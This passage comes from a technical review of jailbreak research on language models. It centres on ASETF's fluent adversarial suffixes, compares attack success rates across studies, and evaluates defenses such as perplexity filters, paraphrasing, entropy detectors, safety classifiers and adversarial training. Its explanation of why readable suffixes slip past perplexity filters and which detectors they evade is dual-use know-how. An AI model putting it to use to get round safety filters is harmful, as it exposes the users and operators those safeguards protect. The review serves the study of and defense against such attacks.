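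The judges don't explain the whole gap. When both papers used a phrase list as the judge, GCG scored 90% in one and 34% in the other, and AutoDAN (Liu) scored 88% and 4%. GCG's developers reported 56% on Llama 2, also well below 90%.

Differences in setup probably explain much of the rest. Wan and colleagues ran a reduced version of GCG that tried about 6,400 candidate suffixes per request, so their 4.2% is weak evidence of what the full attack can do. Nguyen and colleagues allowed about 128,000 candidates, which is closer to normal use. But they tested each suffix on a single randomly sampled reply, so a suffix that usually works could fail by chance. They say they weren't trying to reproduce the original results, and nobody has checked their stricter judge against human labels. Li and colleagues gave GCG the same suffix length and number of search rounds as their own method, which may not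 have suited it.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench*, a standard set of tests for jailbreaks, that the number of tokens the target model generates can change a phrase-based success rate by up to 30%. A short reply may end before the model refuses.

In the table, GCG and AutoDAN (Liu) did far better in Wang and colleagues' tests than in anyone else's. This makes it less likely that ASETF won because the competing attacks were run badly, and more likely that the test conditions favored attacks in general. ASETF would probably also score well below 74% under Nguyen and colleagues' conditions.

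The ranking of the attacks also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues found AutoDAN (Liu) 6 points ahead of GCG on Llama 2 by the GPT judge, but Nguyen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found it far behind. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found it ahead, with 64% to GCG's 34% by their stricter judge. ASETF's 13-point lead over GCG might therefore not hold in another lab either.

### How much does the suffix contribute?

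Wang and colleagues also tried random suffixes, which succeeded 13% of the time on Llama 2 and 22% on Vicuna. This is a useful control because extra text might distract a model or confuse the judge regardless of its content. ASETF succeeded 74% of the time on Llama 2, so the content of the suffix matters.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a second baseline, the original requests with nothing added. None of these succeeded on Llama 2 under any of their three judges. On Vicuna, 30% succeeded by the phrase list and 24% by the stricter judge. Vicuna answers about a quarter of the requests without a suffix, so the random suffixes seem to have made little difference. The 13% for random suffixes on Llama 2 could mean that random text sometimes weakens the refusal, or that GPT-3.5 wrongly accepts some failed replies.

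Neither control shows that the optimized vectors are responsible. Handwritten suffixes with fictional framing similar to ASETF's would test this better.

A fair control should also get as many attempts as the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 a hundred times, at least one reply passed the stricter judge for 50% of the requests, compared with none when they sent each request once. One of them read the replies and put the figure at about 42%. An attack that can try many suffixes and keep the best result benefits just from having more attempts.

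### What happened to ASETF afterward?

The same group changed its judge in its next paper, *DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose method rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix. There, GPT-4o counts a reply as a success only if it is both harmful and consistent with the request, which fixes the main weakness of the ASETF judge prompt. GCG's GPT-judged success rate on Vicuna was 60%, down from 71% in the first ASETF paper. Some of the drop may be due to the change in requests, because the group added several hundred from HarmBench.

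The new paper defines time as the average number of seconds needed to generate one jailbreak prompt. On Vicuna, GCG took 214 seconds, AutoDAN (Zhu) 256 and AutoDAN (Liu) 385. Their success rates were similar, from 60% to 65%.

The DiffusionAttacker comparison omits ASETF without explanation, although the group cites it and tests five other attacks, including GCG and both AutoDANs. This is unfortunate, because they had the method and a better judge to test it with. DiffusionAttacker scored 79% on Vicuna and took 73 seconds, but it's unclear whether that improves on ASETF.

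None of the other later studies tested ASETF. Wan and colleagues used its judge prompt but not the attack, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight other attacks, and Li and colleagues compared LARGO with GCG, AutoDAN (Liu) and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes. An independent test would need the trained translation model or the code to build one. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues said they would put their code on GitHub.

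## Which defenses work against a fluent suffix?

Wang and colleagues designed ASETF to get past perplexity filters but didn't test it against one. They relied on the perplexity of its prompts, which averaged between 33 and 43 on the four target models. GCG's prompts averaged between 1,214 and 1,598, and those of the two methods called AutoDAN averaged between 39 and 54. ASETF's prompts are therefore far more fluent than GCG's but only a little more fluent than those of AutoDAN (Zhu), with a difference of about one point on Vicuna.

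Wang and colleagues must have divided by length to get these scores, although their printed formula omits that step. Without the division, a 30-token prompt could score 33 only if the model gave its tokens a typical probability of 0.89, and ordinary English is much less predictable than that.

### Perplexity filters

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary prompts, which may contain code, typing errors or a language the scoring model handles poorly. A threshold of 1,000 stops most GCG prompts, but the threshold would have to be around 40 to stop ASETF's, and plenty of ordinary text scores above 40.

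Because most users are harmless, a filter's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested a filter that scores each prompt in short stretches. They ran it on fluent attacks and on ordinary prompts chosen to have about the same perplexity. At its best setting, the filter caught 82% of the attacks and flagged 37% of the ordinary prompts. If 40 of every 1,000 prompts were attacks, it would catch about 33 of them and flag 355 harmless prompts, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

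The best evidence that fluent suffixes evade a typical filter comes from a different attack, described in *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025). It builds suffixes from words to which the target model already assigns high probability, so most of the suffixes read like ordinary text. Li and Liu tried eight suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 cut GCG's average success rate across 13 models from 64.7% to 1.0%, but the fluent suffixes' average rate fell only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

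ASETF would probably pass the same filter. However, Wang and colleagues scored the whole prompt, which starts with the harmful request in normal English, and this lowers the average. A filter that scored the suffix separately might catch more. Li and Liu suggest this for their own attack but didn't try it.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested one defense, in which ChatGPT reworded each prompt before the target model saw it. The table shows the success rates as judged by GPT-3.5.

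| Attack | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 61% | 21% | 71% | 32% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 67% | 19% | 65% | 33% |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 63% | 21% | 60% | 29% |
| ASETF | 74% | 37% | 75% | 48% |

Paraphrasing lowered every attack's success rate, but ASETF kept half of its success on Llama 2 while the others kept about a third. This fits the idea that its suffixes work partly through their meaning, since a paraphrase changes many of the words and should remove most of the effect that depends on exact tokens.

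The "before" figures for Vicuna don't fit the test Wang and colleagues describe. They present it as a test of suffixes optimized for one request each, and the "before" figures for Llama 2 match their earlier results for such suffixes, but those for Vicuna match their results for universal suffixes. ASETF had scored 82% on Vicuna with a new suffix for each request, while the "before" figure here is 75%. They may have tested different kinds of suffix on the two models or copied figures from the wrong table. If only the "before" figures are wrong, paraphrasing lowered ASETF's score on Vicuna by 34 points instead of 27.

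The test also needed a control in which ChatGPT paraphrased the requests with no suffix. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna answered about a quarter of the plain requests, so the suffix may account for only part of the 48%. Paraphrasing still isn't enough by itself, because it leaves success rates of 37% and 48%. It can also remove details that matter to ordinary users from their prompts.

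### Looking for a change within the prompt

Even if a suffix is fluent, the text may change in some measurable way where the request ends and the suffix begins. Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for this change in the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees it. For position $t$, the entropy is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

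where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is low when the model expects one particular token and high when many tokens seem about equally likely.

Chatbot operators usually put fixed instructions, called the system prompt, before each user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the entropies in these instructions as a baseline. They take each entropy in the user's message, subtract the baseline's median and divide by a measure of its spread. The result, $Z_t$, is positive where the model is more uncertain than usual. The detector then keeps a running total,

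$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t),$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5. Scores of −0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 leave the total at zero. If a suffix follows in which every token scores 0.8, the total reaches 5.6 at the seventh token and sets off the alarm. No single token in the suffix is remarkable, but the excess adds up. The last point at which the total was zero gives an estimate of where the suffix starts.

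For their main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 attack prompts and the same number of ordinary ones, again matched for perplexity. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.67, the same as flagging every prompt. Measuring perplexity over short stretches of the prompt raised F1 to between 0.74 and 0.83 on six open models, and the entropy detector reached 0.77 to 0.85.

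This improvement is modest and may not come from entropy. On Llama 2, entropy scored 0.82, while a running total of how surprising each token was (the quantity used to compute perplexity) scored 0.87. The gain seems to come from adding up small deviations instead of looking for one suspicious stretch.

The tests covered GCG, both AutoDANs, AdvPrompter and BEAST (another token-search method), but not ASETF. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the entropy detector lost its advantage. It averaged 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best stretch-based filter. Both are lower than in the main test, partly because attacks made up a smaller share of the prompts. ASETF would also be missing from the attacks used to tune such a detector. And because GPT-J writes ASETF's suffix to follow naturally from the request,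 the suffix may raise the entropy less than one found by token search.

### Filters that judge content

ASETF leaves the harmful request in plain words at the start of the prompt, and the attack is only useful if the reply is harmful. A defense can therefore classify the request or the reply by its meaning, regardless of how the suffix is written.

Li and Liu applied Meta's Llama Guard 3 to the target models' replies. It blocked 52% to 56% of them for random, GCG and fluent suffixes alike. The attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 8.5% for GCG and from 76.9% to 17.5% for the fluent suffixes. Li and Liu attribute the fluent suffixes' higher remaining success rate to variety. The eight fluent suffixes tended to fail on different requests, so at least one was more likely to succeed on each request.

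Other classifiers did much better. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen existing defenses with a new one on 100 requests and three open models. The table gives averages over the three models for GCG and for AutoDAN (Liu), the attack in those tests most similar to ASETF. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. Llama Guard, here in an earlier version, and WildGuard are classifiers that read the reply.

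| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN (Liu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 38% |
| Llama Guard | 15% | 27% |
| WildGuard | 1% | 2% |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM work well against gibberish but do little against readable text, whereas WildGuard stops nearly everything. These figures don't include harmless prompts, so a classifier that blocked every reply would reduce attack success to zero. The attackers also weren't trying to fool the classifiers.

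Running a classifier on every message is slow. WildGuard added more than two seconds per prompt in these tests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using their entropy detector to decide which prompts the classifier should check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this cut calls to Llama Guard by up to 42%, while the share of attacks caught fell only from 85% to 82%.

### Classifiers on deployed chatbots

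The most thoroughly tested classifiers of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic reports that the first version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests but increased computing costs by 23.7%, and that participants in a public bounty program still found one universal jailbreak.

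*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A classifier that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one. Both evaluate the reply together with the prompt, because a reply in coded language can look innocent on its own. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and none that worked on all eight.

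Those testers were people, and automated attacks may be a harder test. Experts outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one automated attack got 92% to 100% of queries past the latest classifier deployed at the time, in a test with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models. Anthropic later brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier, which blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That is a good result, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles unfamiliar techniques.

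The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The requests in the ASETF paper include ones about cheating in exams and manipulating financial markets, so these classifiers are unlikely to stop them, with or without a suffix. For such requests, the main protection is the model's own safety training.

Protection varies widely between companies. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found hundreds of universal combinations for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they left out attacks that optimize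 a prompt against a particular model, such as GCG, which would also exclude ASETF.

Li and Liu tested their fluent suffixes, unchanged, on Claude Haiku 4.5, a recent closed model, and the suffixes succeeded 5.4% of the time. A plain affirmative phrase in place of the suffix succeeded 4.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. This is only a little evidence, but it suggests that fluency wasn't enough to make the suffixes transfer, at least for this attack.

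### Training the model to resist

Wang and colleagues proposed using ASETF's suffixes as training data but didn't try it. Li and Liu tried a similar defense, training two models to resist four of their own fluent suffixes and testing them on four others found by a different search. The new suffixes still succeeded 63.8% of the time against the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 1.5% of the time against the one with 7 billion. A fresh search against the larger model found no suffix that worked, and that model refused just 1.7% of harmless requests. These results are encouraging for the larger model, but they come from a single training setup and one family of attacks. They don't show whether training on ASETF's suffixes would help a model resist other fluent attacks.

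Another approach skips the text and trains on embedding attacks directly. In its simplest form, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\right],$$

where $x$ is the embeddings of a harmful request, $\delta$ is a change of limited size $\epsilon$, $r$ is a refusal and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The inner step finds the change that makes a refusal least likely, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Embedding attacks are fast enough for a developer to run a new one at every training step, which would be hopeless with GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed this kind of training for language models in 2024 and found that it made several open models more resistant to GCG.

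It might well weaken ASETF's first stage, which is itself an embedding attack. But a whole suffix of freely chosen vectors differs from small changes to the request's embeddings. And if a translated suffix works by making the request look like part of a story, resistance to shifted vectors may not help much.

Du and colleagues propose TrapSuffix, a defense that interferes with the search for a suffix. They choose 100 tokens that are rare in ordinary text and fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing these "trap" tokens score well in an attacker's search. The training also makes the model more likely to respond harmlessly to such suffixes. The search should therefore either get stuck on a suffix that doesn't work or find one that contains a trap token, which the defender can recognize.

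Du and colleagues state in their abstract that this reduces average attack success to below 0.01%. Their results table gives the average as 0.01, a proportion, so the correct figure is about 1%. That figure excludes successful jailbreaks whose prompts contained a trap token. With those included, five attacks tested on three models with 100 requests succeeded in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, and 109 of the successful prompts contained a trap token. Without a defense, the average was 53%. The improvement is large by either count and extends to readable prompts. AutoDAN (Liu) succeeded on 4 of 300 attempts, compared with 139 on the undefended models.

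These numbers warrant caution because Du and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same 100 harmful requests. They also tested GCG with full knowledge of the trap tokens, and it never succeeded. But that test used only 25 requests, and GCG succeeds on only about four of them even without the defense. The fine-tuning lowered Vicuna's general-knowledge test score from 54.6% to 50.4%, although the other two models lost less than two points.

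Du and colleagues didn't test their defense against ASETF. Unlike in the attacks they did test, GPT-J chooses the final words. It has learned to write like Wikipedia, so a trap token is unlikely to survive the translation even if the optimized vectors drift toward one. The defense's fine-tuning might still make those vectors less effective. Du and colleagues say that their defense doesn't cover attacks that work purely through the meaning of the prompt, and some of ASETF's suffixes may work that way.
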